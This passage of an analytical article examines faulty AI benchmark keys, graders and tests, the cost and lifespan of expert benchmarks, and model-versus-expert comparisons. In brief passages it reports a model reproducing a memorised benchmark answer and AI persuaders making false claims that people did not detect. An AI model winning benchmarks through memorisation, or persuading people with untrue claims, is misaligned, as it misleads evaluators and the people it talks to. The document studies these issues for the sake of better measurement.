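Only 19 of the 308 errors were the model's. But the total combines two kinds of audit, because for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt it includes faulty questions that the model may have passed. Of the 250 questions the model definitely failed, the auditors blamed the question or key for 143, the grader for 95 and the model for 12.

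Some of the errors were simple. One HLE question asked for the ratio of two quantities of the form "one minus a cosine", and the key gave −√2, which is impossible because such quantities are never negative. The question writer had derived the right expression but made a mistake in the last step. The correct answer was 2 − √2.

Other flaws take a specialist to notice. A CritPt question asked for the lowest energy, to three decimal places, of a standard model of interacting spins on a honeycomb lattice. It gave the interaction strength but not the full formula for the energy. Physicists write such formulas with either of two sets of operators, one half the size of the other. Each term multiplies two operators, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the formula.

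The 95 grader errors came mostly from programs that compare the form of two expressions. PHYBench's grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same value written as √6P/18. Model judges make mistakes of this kind too. Two of them marked answers to a cleaned-up version of Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Human auditors reviewed cases where the two disagreed, and the judge built for Omni-MATH was wrong in 96.4% of them. The judges disagreed more often on harder problems.

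Grading seems to matter even more on CritPt. Ansari and colleagues reviewed 56 of its 70 questions and, before repairing any, marked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers against their own solutions. The model scored 82.6%, while Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on the full set. Even if the model had failed all 14 of the other questions, it would have scored 66% on the full set, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap. The official grader may have rejected correct answers, some official solutions may be wrong, and the tools the Yale team gave the model may have helped it. The reviewers, who were allowed to use AI, may also have sometimes made the same mistake as the model. Comparing the reviewers' solutions with the official ones would help settle this.

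Agreement on the Yale labels was mediocre. Two reviewers independently labelled 196 of the 250 failed questions and agreed on 71% of them, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.46, assuming they used the three labels in about the same proportions as the final tally. But in 34 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the grader, which doesn't affect whether the model was wrong. On 13 of the HLE questions, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model. If all 13 were the model's mistakes, its corrected score on HLE-Physics would still be about 71% or higher.

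The before and after scores also come from different sets of questions. On the four benchmarks where the team audited only failures, it dropped the faulty questions instead of repairing them. Dropping questions that a model failed automatically raises its score, so the corrected score is reliable only to the extent that the dropped questions were in fact faulty. Ansari and colleagues reply that in many of these cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the reference solution was wrong. Nobody audited the questions the model passed, which may also contain faults, so the 86 faulty questions out of 202 in HLE-Physics (43%) are a minimum.

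### When the key is a test suite

Software benchmarks use tests instead of written answers, and those tests can be wrong in much the same ways. SWE-bench takes real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the request and the code, and its solution has to pass hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to remove unfair tasks. Three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed review became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to report progress.

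In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, even though three engineers had approved each one in 2024.

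The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the request. One task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that used another name failed immediately. Other tests checked for extra features because the original programmer had fixed several problems at once and the task described only one of them.

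OpenAI also found that every model it tested had seen some of the tasks in training and could reproduce the original fix or the exact task wording for some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the request didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while memorisation raised them, and the effect of memorisation grew as models learned more about the benchmark.

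OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation within months. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as possibly broken. In one, AI agents examined each task and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken (34%). OpenAI's overall estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

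Because 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. Engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. An audit that starts from a model's failures misses faults that favour the model.

Scientific programming combines both sorts of difficulty, since the tests compare a program's output with numbers that someone had to compute correctly. SciCode, a standard benchmark, breaks research problems into steps that build on one another. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 65 of its test problems and found 263 defects, of which 192 caused correct solutions to fail. Those 192 defects affected 54% of the steps and 58 of the 64 problems that could be repaired. The one problem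 that could not be repaired had no unique answer.

About three quarters of those 192 defects could be recognised only by someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics. One formula had a sign error that broke a conservation property a specialist would expect. Other tests required the output to match the key to about one part in 10¹⁵, which is stricter than the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic allows.

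A problem counts as solved only if every step passes, so one bad test can make a correct solution fail. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 58% to 98% of steps and from 23% to 92% of whole problems. Before the corrections, the strongest models of 2026 were within four points of one another on the public leaderboard, and GPT-5.6 Sol was level with its predecessor. The twelve models that Hu and colleagues tested now score between 84% and 98% on steps. The researchers did all the reviewing themselves, so an outside check would be useful, especially of whether the details they added made any questions easier.

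### Why keys look worse as models improve

The share of apparent errors that come from the key depends on the model as well as on the benchmark. Suppose that a share *b* of the keys is wrong, that a model always loses the point on those questions, and that it misses a share *q* of the sound ones. Out of all questions, it fails *b* because of the key and (1 − *b*) × *q* through its own mistakes, so

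share of apparent errors due to the key = b / (b + (1 − b) × q)

If 10 of a benchmark's 100 questions have wrong keys, a model that misses 20% of the 90 sound questions makes 18 real mistakes, so wrong keys account for 10 of its 28 apparent errors, or 36%. A better model that misses only 5% of the sound questions on the same benchmark makes 4.5 real mistakes on average, so wrong keys account for 10 of 14.5 apparent errors, or 69%. When an audit attributes most errors to the key, that may therefore reflect the model's skill more than the question writers' carelessness.

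In HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 98 of the 202 questions on every attempt, and 86 of those 98 were faulty. The other 12 were among the 116 questions without faults. The grader was wrong on four of them and the model on eight. With *b* at 86/202 and *q* at 12/116, the formula gives exactly 86/98, or about 88%. This isn't much of a test of the formula, because both inputs come from the same count.

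A better test is to apply the formula to a weaker model and to single attempts. On the 116 retained questions, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 21% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, 61%. With *b* still at 86/202, the formula predicts that faulty questions cause 78% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 55% of Qwen's. The two models' scores on all 202 questions give almost the same figures. Qwen failed about 153 questions in an average run. Its miss rate on the retained questions accounts for 71 of those failures, so the other 82, or 54%, were on faulty questions. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 77%.

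The predictions are slightly too high because models sometimes match a faulty key. These two did so about 5% of the time, and Kimi K3, another open model, did so about 12% of the time. Assuming that a model always loses a point when the key is wrong is therefore a reasonable approximation here, but it would fail on a benchmark that models had memorised or one with very weak tests.

Faulty keys also limit how high a score can go. If models almost never match a wrong key, the highest possible score is only a little above 1 − *b*. The roughly 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified would put the limit near 84% for a model that had not memorised anything. Progress had slowed at 80.9%. As with GDPval, a forecaster could have mistaken this limit for a slowdown in the models' progress. The safest way to avoid this mistake is to audit a random sample of questions, including some that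 the model got right, before interpreting a plateau.

### How filtering concentrates the errors

Benchmark developers often try questions on existing models and keep the ones the models miss. This makes a test harder, but a question with a wrong key will nearly always pass the filter, however easy it is. If 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the models miss half of the others, about 10% of the questions that pass the filter will have wrong keys. That share rises to 21% if the models miss only 20% of the correctly keyed questions, and to 51% if they miss only 5%.

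So even if people write questions as carefully as ever, benchmarks will get worse as models improve unless reviewers catch more of the faults. To bring the share of faulty questions from 21% back down to 5%, reviewers would have to catch four fifths of them without throwing out any sound ones. FrontierMath's second reviewers seem to have caught far fewer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* is less exposed to this problem because it accepts questions that up to three of five models can answer. GPQA's diamond subset instead keeps questions that other experts answered correctly, and its answer keys have proved comparatively accurate.

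There is some evidence of this effect in HLE. If wrong keys helped easy questions get through, models should do better on the repaired questions than on the rest. An estimated 26% of the text-only questions had a changed question or answer. With that estimate, the results of Zhai and colleagues imply that Grok 4.1 solved 43% of these questions after repair but only 24% of the rest. All seven models did better on the repaired questions, although for Gemini 3 Pro the difference was only about one point.

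Other explanations are possible. The repairs may have added helpful details, the reviewers may have been too ready to accept answers that several models agreed on, and the rest of the exam still includes the 689 uncertain questions, some of which must have wrong keys. Auditing a sample of the questions that HLE's filter rejected would help distinguish these explanations. If filtering is the main cause, faults should be much rarer among the rejected questions than among the accepted ones.

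## What does an expert question cost, and how long does it stay useful?

Catching more faults in expert-written questions means paying experts for more hours, and checking was already most of the work on GPQA, the 2023 set of science questions. One of its creators gave a rough breakdown in a post on NYU's site. Writing a question took about 30 minutes, the two expert checks took 15 minutes each, and the three attempts by people from other fields took 20 minutes each. That makes two hours per question, three quarters of it checking, though the non-experts actually averaged over 35 minutes per attempt. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and the project cost about $120,000, not counting the creator's salary. The full set has 546 questions, according to *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?*, so each cost about $220, or about $600 if the total is spread over only the 198 "diamond" questions.

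### What one item costs

Research-level mathematics questions cost far more. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that for Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematician earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. In May 2025, thirty mathematicians spent a weekend in Berkeley finishing the set and found ten such problems, or six person-days per problem. That excludes preparation, and Epoch AI expected participants to arrive with a problem in hand. Job adverts that seem to relate to the easier tiers offered $300 to $1,000 per problem.

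Epoch AI's later corrections showed that the higher price didn't prevent mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) paid far less per question. Its nearly 1,000 contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, as Epoch AI notes. That averages $200 for each of its 2,500 questions, but the average excludes the time of contributors who won little or nothing, the work on rejected questions, and two rounds of expert review.

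The cheapest approach is to buy work that somebody else has already paid for, as the Remote Labor Index did for its benchmark of freelance projects such as product animations and interior designs. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that freelancers received an average of $41 for an old work sample. The original clients had paid about $600 per project, and the freelancers reported spending 29 hours on each.

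When people have to grade the answers, writing the questions can become a small part of the cost. A GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average, so the 1,320 deliverables took about 9,200 hours of work. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took a grader over an hour. With nine comparisons per task on 220 tasks, grading took about 2,000 hours for each model, or nearly 14,000 hours for the seven models in the paper. The true total may be lower if graders often ranked several deliverables in one sitting. At GPQA's rate of $100 an hour, grading one model would cost about $200,000, which is more than all of GPQA cost.

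In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had experts grade six models' long answers to 413 questions about European business decisions. Two evaluators graded the answers to each question, taking about five hours each. The paper reports more than 4,000 hours of grading, which doesn't include the time spent writing questions. An automatic filter rejected a question if a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met more than 60% of its checklist, and question writers needed about 30 attempts per question to get past it. Arnal and colleagues calculate that 150 questions, or about 1,500 hours of grading, would have been more than enough to rank the six models reliably. Ranking models closer together in ability would take more questions.

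METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead has to pay for timing people. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used over 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of those hours went on the 104 longer tasks, since the other 66 take at most half a minute, so each longer task needed about 24 hours of timing on average. METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. At that minimum rate, timing each longer task costs about $1,200.

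Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. That is the cost if the person succeeds, but only 286 of the 558 attempts on METR's longer tasks succeeded, and the success rate was often below half on the longest ones. If half the attempts failed after running to full length, each usable timing would cost $16,000 or more.

Paying graders a low hourly rate can also be a false economy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), another version of the METR paper, compares how outside contractors and the maintainers of a piece of software scored proposed changes to it. Contractors took eight minutes per submission and their scores correlated at 50–60%, while maintainers took three and a half minutes and their scores correlated at 88–91%.

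In the table, asterisks mark figures calculated from published ones. The others are published.

| Benchmark | Making the item | Checking it | Grading the answers | Money per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours* | Answer key | $220* |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 48 hours* | Unknown | Program | $7,500 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Unknown | Two rounds of review | Answer key | $200* |
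| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours (original project) | Unknown | Three judges | $41 |
| GDPval | 7 hours (doing the task) | Five reviews | Over 9 hours per model* | Unknown |
| EuroExec | About 30 attempts | Automatic filter | 1.7 hours per model* | Unknown |
| METR's longer tasks | 24 hours (timing people)* | Unknown | Program | $1,200 at minimum pay* |

The price of a question depends much more on the benchmark's design than on its date. HLE and Tier 4 both date from 2025, but a Tier 4 question cost almost 40 times as much as an HLE question.

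### How long a benchmark lasts

A benchmark's useful life runs from its release to its saturation, so its length depends on what counts as saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and scored each by how tightly the top five models cluster. With *s*₁ as the best score, *s*₅ as the fifth best and *n* as the number of questions, they calculate

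SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

SE is the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores. The index approaches 1 when the gap is small relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated when its index is 0.7 or higher, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks meet that threshold.

That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to divide by the square root of *n*, where ordinary sampling theory divides by *n*. They used the root so that a few enormous test sets wouldn't dominate the results. On a test of 198 questions where the best model scores 96% and the fifth best 93%, their formula gives an index of 0.88, which is high saturation, but dividing by *n* gives 0.18, which is low. In their sensitivity check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category after this change, although the ranking from most to least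 saturated was similar. Because a larger *n* lowers the index for any given gap in scores, the formula also builds in part of their finding that larger test sets saturate less.

Among benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls this trend suggestive, though it isn't statistically significant. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

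A snapshot like this can't show how long each benchmark stayed useful, so we have to look at their individual histories. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test from 2020, stayed useful for about four years. Lee notes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and errors in the questions put the practical maximum near 93%. GPQA appeared at the end of 2023 and saturated two years later, in the judgment of Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI.

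Besiroglu and colleagues announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Its easier tiers stayed useful for about 19 months, and Tier 4 for about 13 months after the Berkeley meeting, if that usefulness ended with the corrected version of June 2026 and Claude Fable 5's high scores on it. GPT-5 Pro had once held the Tier 4 record with only 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Both periods may have been shorter, because faulty problems hid some of the models' progress.

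METR replaced its first task suite, from March 2025, with a larger one in January 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already described the new suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model fails too few of the tasks, its estimated time horizon becomes very uncertain rather than levelling off. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

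Cost per month of useful life is the money spent on a benchmark divided by the months it lasted. If people grade the answers, the total has to include grading:

cost per month = (building cost + models tested × grading cost per model) / months of useful life

Every benchmark in the next table uses an answer key or a program for grading, so grading adds little to the cost. The spending column includes only costs with a public figure, and asterisks again mark calculated amounts.

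| Benchmark | Useful life | Spending | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24 months | $120,000 | $5,000* |
| FrontierMath, easier tiers | 19 months* | Unknown | Unknown |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13 months* | $375,000 in fees* | $29,000* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Over 14 months, not saturated by April 2026 | $500,000 in prizes | Below $36,000* |
| METR's first suite | 10 months* | $126,000 for timing* | $13,000* |
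| METR's expanded suite | 3 months* | Unknown | Unknown |

Each month of usefulness cost almost six times as much for Tier 4 as for GPQA, and the real ratio is probably higher, because the Tier 4 figure leaves out travel, review and later repairs. But a handful of benchmarks with different definitions of saturation doesn't establish a trend.

Listing only saturated benchmarks also makes the recent ones look short-lived, even if benchmarks last as long as they used to. A benchmark from January 2026 that had saturated by December can't have lasted more than 11 months, while one from 2020 could have lasted six years. A fair estimate would also count unsaturated benchmarks, with their ages so far. HLE's top score was still 44.7% in April 2026, and the best model on the Remote Labor Index scored 4% in February 2026. Useful lives may well be shrinking, at least for self-contained problems with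 checkable answers, but nobody has yet shown this with a sample that includes unsaturated benchmarks.

### Are benchmarks doomed?

The pessimistic view is that a hard benchmark now costs millions of dollars and takes months to build, and that models may solve it before it is finished. The host of an Epoch AI podcast put this view to Burnham and to Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch.

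Adamczewski's own project, MirrorCode, supports the pessimist's view. In it, a model gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. He meant it to be very hard. By the time of the podcast, models had solved many of the early tasks, and in April 2026 METR, which helped develop MirrorCode, published early results in which a model rebuilt a 16,000-line program. Models still failed only on the largest programs, of around 100,000 lines, and Adamczewski guessed that they might solve those too with a bigger computing budget.

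He and Burnham nevertheless think that benchmark budgets will grow, because people will pay more to know what AI can do as it becomes more powerful. If every other benchmark had saturated, the last unsaturated one would be extremely valuable. Burnham suggests measuring benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue, and even $10 million is small by that measure.

Funding from AI companies creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. There is no sign that this access helped GPT-5 Pro, since five of the eight problems it solved were among the 20 that OpenAI can't see. But outsiders could check this only because Epoch AI had held some problems back.

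The supply of experts is harder to expand than the budget. GPQA's creator found that most people with the deepest expertise already have good jobs and don't need extra income. Lee expects many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt tasks lasting several weeks.

Another reply is that AI speeds up benchmark building. Adamczewski guessed a factor of two when pressed for a number, but noted that people estimate such speed-ups badly. How much that helps depends on how long models will need to master the tasks. If they will need nine months and the benchmark takes six to build, it will be useful for three months, and halving the building time doubles that to six. If models need only four months, the faster process leaves a single month. The speed-up also applies mainly to programming. In mathematics, Burnham says, the bottleneck is coming up with ideas for problems, and models aren't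 yet good at finding suitable ones. He recommends releasing a small sample early and abandoning the project if models solve it.

Burnham also argues that a benchmark is informative even if models have saturated it by the day of release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. This is right, but a forecaster learns only that models had the ability by that date, not when they acquired it or how fast they are improving. The benchmark's useful life is zero, so its cost per month is undefined.

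The optimists have the stronger argument about benchmarks in general, because models still can't do many things. But that doesn't mean the kind of test most forecasts rely on will survive, and Burnham himself thinks it won't.

### Four features to give up

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Burnham declared the standard recipe for reasoning tests obsolete. That recipe calls for text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take experts no more than several hours, and can be done by experts but not by models. He advises giving up at least one of these features. The need for human graders depends on which features are given up.

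Tasks that use more than text don't have to add grading work. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked at which step each part is first used. Top models scored around 40%. Anyone can mark the answers, and one person can build such a test in a week. But if the model has to produce something visual, people usually have to judge it. Three experts judged each project in the original Remote Labor Index study. Their job has been easy so far because the failures are crude (one model asked to draw the Superman logo submitted an unrecognisable blob), but it will require finer judgments as models improve.

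Longer tasks don't need human graders either, as long as the goal is precise enough for a program to check or the task is a game with a clear winner. But developers still need people to establish how hard the task is, which becomes so expensive that they may skip it. For example, nobody timed a programmer on MirrorCode, and Adamczewski guessed that its 16,000-line program would take a person several weeks.

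Giving up easy grading creates by far the most work for experts. Burnham proposes using institutions that already judge human work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students', with two judges and a detailed marking scheme for each solution. He suggests that AI systems could also compete for best-paper awards, publish in law reviews or enter short-story contests. Adamczewski thinks reviewers might spend 5% or 10% of their reviewing time on AI papers, perhaps for generous pay from the labs. Using existing institutions would save the cost of recruiting and training graders, but the benchmark would also have those institutions' weaknesses. Some academic fields are already short of referees, and referees often disagree, as they did in the NeurIPS experiments. Burnham is doubtful about having AI models make the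 qualitative judgments instead.

The remaining option is to set tasks that no expert can do. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a program tests each proposed solution, and a mathematician confirms it before it counts. Expert work shifts from grading to writing the program. According to a call for problems on 3Blue1Brown's site, pay usually depends on the program's complexity. This option therefore works only for problems where someone can write a reliable check without knowing the answer.

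Optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, also have no human ceiling, and a computer can measure the result, but comparing it with what people can do becomes difficult. METR (2026) proposes comparing how much an AI agent and a human would each have to spend to reach the same score, and warns that many such comparisons stop being useful once models are very good. METR has tried to estimate what the human work cost in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement, rather than timing anyone, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour, a figure METR calls very uncertain.

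## Where have models overtaken the experts?

A claim that a model has overtaken the experts depends on a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same tasks. Good baselines are expensive, as METR's timing costs show. A low baseline may reflect a short time limit, missing tools or a lack of incentive as much as the difficulty of the work.

### Virology

SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention, and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts drew the questions from their own lab work. The virologists SecureBio recruited had almost six years of research experience on average. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing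 who had written them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

The virologists who took the test answered only questions in their declared specialities and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, about a year before the test existed, was the earliest model to beat the median virologist.

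The virologists could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a group of biology tests in a similar format, in which experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and colleagues. If the same rules applied to VCT, the virologists could not ask a colleague for help, as they normally would when an experiment fails.

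The models' lead is real, but the scoring is also strict, so the virologists know far more than a score of 22% suggests. A test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. If there are seven statements and each judgment is independent, a score of 22% corresponds to judging about 81% of individual statements correctly, and a score of 58% to about 93%.

Scores have kept rising. In April 2026 SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, higher than any virologist who had taken the test, though the virologists had typically answered only some of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In September Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. An older version of Anthropic's testing software had scored Opus 5 at 59% and Mythos 5 at 56%, so differences of a few points between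 these models mean little. Models that anyone can download are not far behind. On the text-only questions, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 52.1% for its own model and 50.5% for Kimi K3, compared with 21.1% for experts.

VCT's answers represent the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus and that models are surprisingly good at it. As with the radiologists, a system that predicts the majority can beat every member of the panel. SecureBio also found a few cases where AI systems consistently disagreed with the answer key. Without an audit, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 41% is due to model errors rather than errors in the key.

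Models have outscored experts on most multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows. They did worse when they had to write the answer. For OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), researchers turned 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into short-answer ones. Each protocol contained a serious error, and the test-taker had to use the failed result to work out how to fix it. Among nineteen scientists with PhDs, the median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. In August 2025 every model OpenAI tested scored below both figures, including o3, which had beaten nearly all the virologists on VCT.

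### Medicine

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for scoring replies, and GPT-4.1 judges which ones each reply meets. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians agreed with one another. That standard is low if physicians agree no more often than GDPval's graders, who agreed with one another 71% of the time.

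Physicians who wrote replies unaided got the lowest scores. They could improve replies from models available in September 2024, so they could still see what was missing. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. OpenAI later reported a score of 67.2% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode, compared with 59.8% for o3 and 32.0% for GPT-4o.

The criteria reward completeness, so a doctor who writes a short, correct reply is at a disadvantage. A high average also hides bad replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that performance fell by a third in the worst case, and that models were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

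A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, gave the physicians better conditions. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had specialists in the relevant field answer every task, with web access and no time limit. About a third of the tasks came from physicians who were trying to make models fail. Onyeije (2026) describes a penalty of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which stops models from gaining points by writing more. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 43.7 for the physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in the product ChatGPT for Clinicians.

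The grader was also GPT-5.4, and bias toward its own outputs could explain the plain model's 4.4-point lead. Such bias is less likely to explain all of the product's 15-point lead. Physicians could help settle the question by grading a sample of both sets of replies without knowing the source of each.

### Persuasion, measured in donations

In virology and medicine, experts' opinions determine the score, through an answer key or a list of criteria. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured donations instead. They hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers held text conversations with strangers, who could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Other participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

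The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the gap of 14.7 pence is much too large to be due to chance. The canvassers had good reason to try hard, since they earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

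In the other three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured, on a 100-point scale, how far a conversation moved someone's opinion on a UK policy. One group of persuaders was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

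The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Typing may also have handicapped the canvassers, who might do better in person.

A donation doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, but its size doesn't show whether the persuader told the truth. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Results also depend on when they are measured. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers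 had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Executive decisions

Human experts outperformed models on EuroExec, the benchmark of European business decisions. The experts solved 92.4% of the questions they answered, while Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. Arnal and colleagues count a question as solved if the answer averages at least 3 out of 5 on general ratings and meets at least 60% of a checklist. On GDPval, by contrast, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons.

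The design favoured the experts. They answered only 33 of the 413 questions, and each answer came from the person who had written the question and its checklist. The automatic filter had also removed questions that a small model handled well. On the general ratings, which don't depend on the checklist, the experts averaged 4.33 and Fable 5 averaged 4.14, so most of the gap comes from the checklist, whose points the expert had already decided were essential.

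But the evaluators, who didn't know which answer was human, also ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers in 49 of 66 rankings (74%). This result is harder to dismiss, even though the same evaluators had graded the answers against the checklist. Experts probably still write better answers about situations they know first-hand, but by a smaller margin than 92% to 57%.

Arnal and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v4-Pro as a judge. It ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences, giving Fable 5 an average rating of 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 where they gave 3.04. It was also stricter on the checklists, giving GPT-5.5 51% of the points instead of 58%. Because a question counts as solved only above a fixed threshold, errors like these can change how many count as solved even if the ranking is right.

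On individual questions, the judge's ranking of the answers matched an expert's better than two experts' rankings matched each other. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and an expert and 0.34 to 0.43 between experts. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.34 means two experts put a pair of answers in the same order 67% of the time. Tau depends only on order, so the judge's more extreme scores can't fully explain its higher figure, which Arnal and colleagues call an artefact of those scores. The judge may be more consistent than a person who has to read six answers of 7,500 words each.

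The experts worked under very different conditions in these comparisons, and only the persuasion study is known to have paid them for results.

| Comparison | Experts | Time and tools | Paid for results? | Experts' result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virologists, in their own specialities | Web access | Unknown | 22.1% | 59% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| Laboratory protocols, short answers | 19 scientists with PhDs | Unknown | Unknown | 42% median, 54% consensus | Below 42% (August 2025) |
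| HealthBench Professional | Physicians in the relevant speciality | Web access, no time limit | Unknown | 43.7 | 59.0 |
| Donations | 18 professional canvassers | Text chat, about 10 minutes | Prizes for the top four | 6.6 pence | 21.3 pence |
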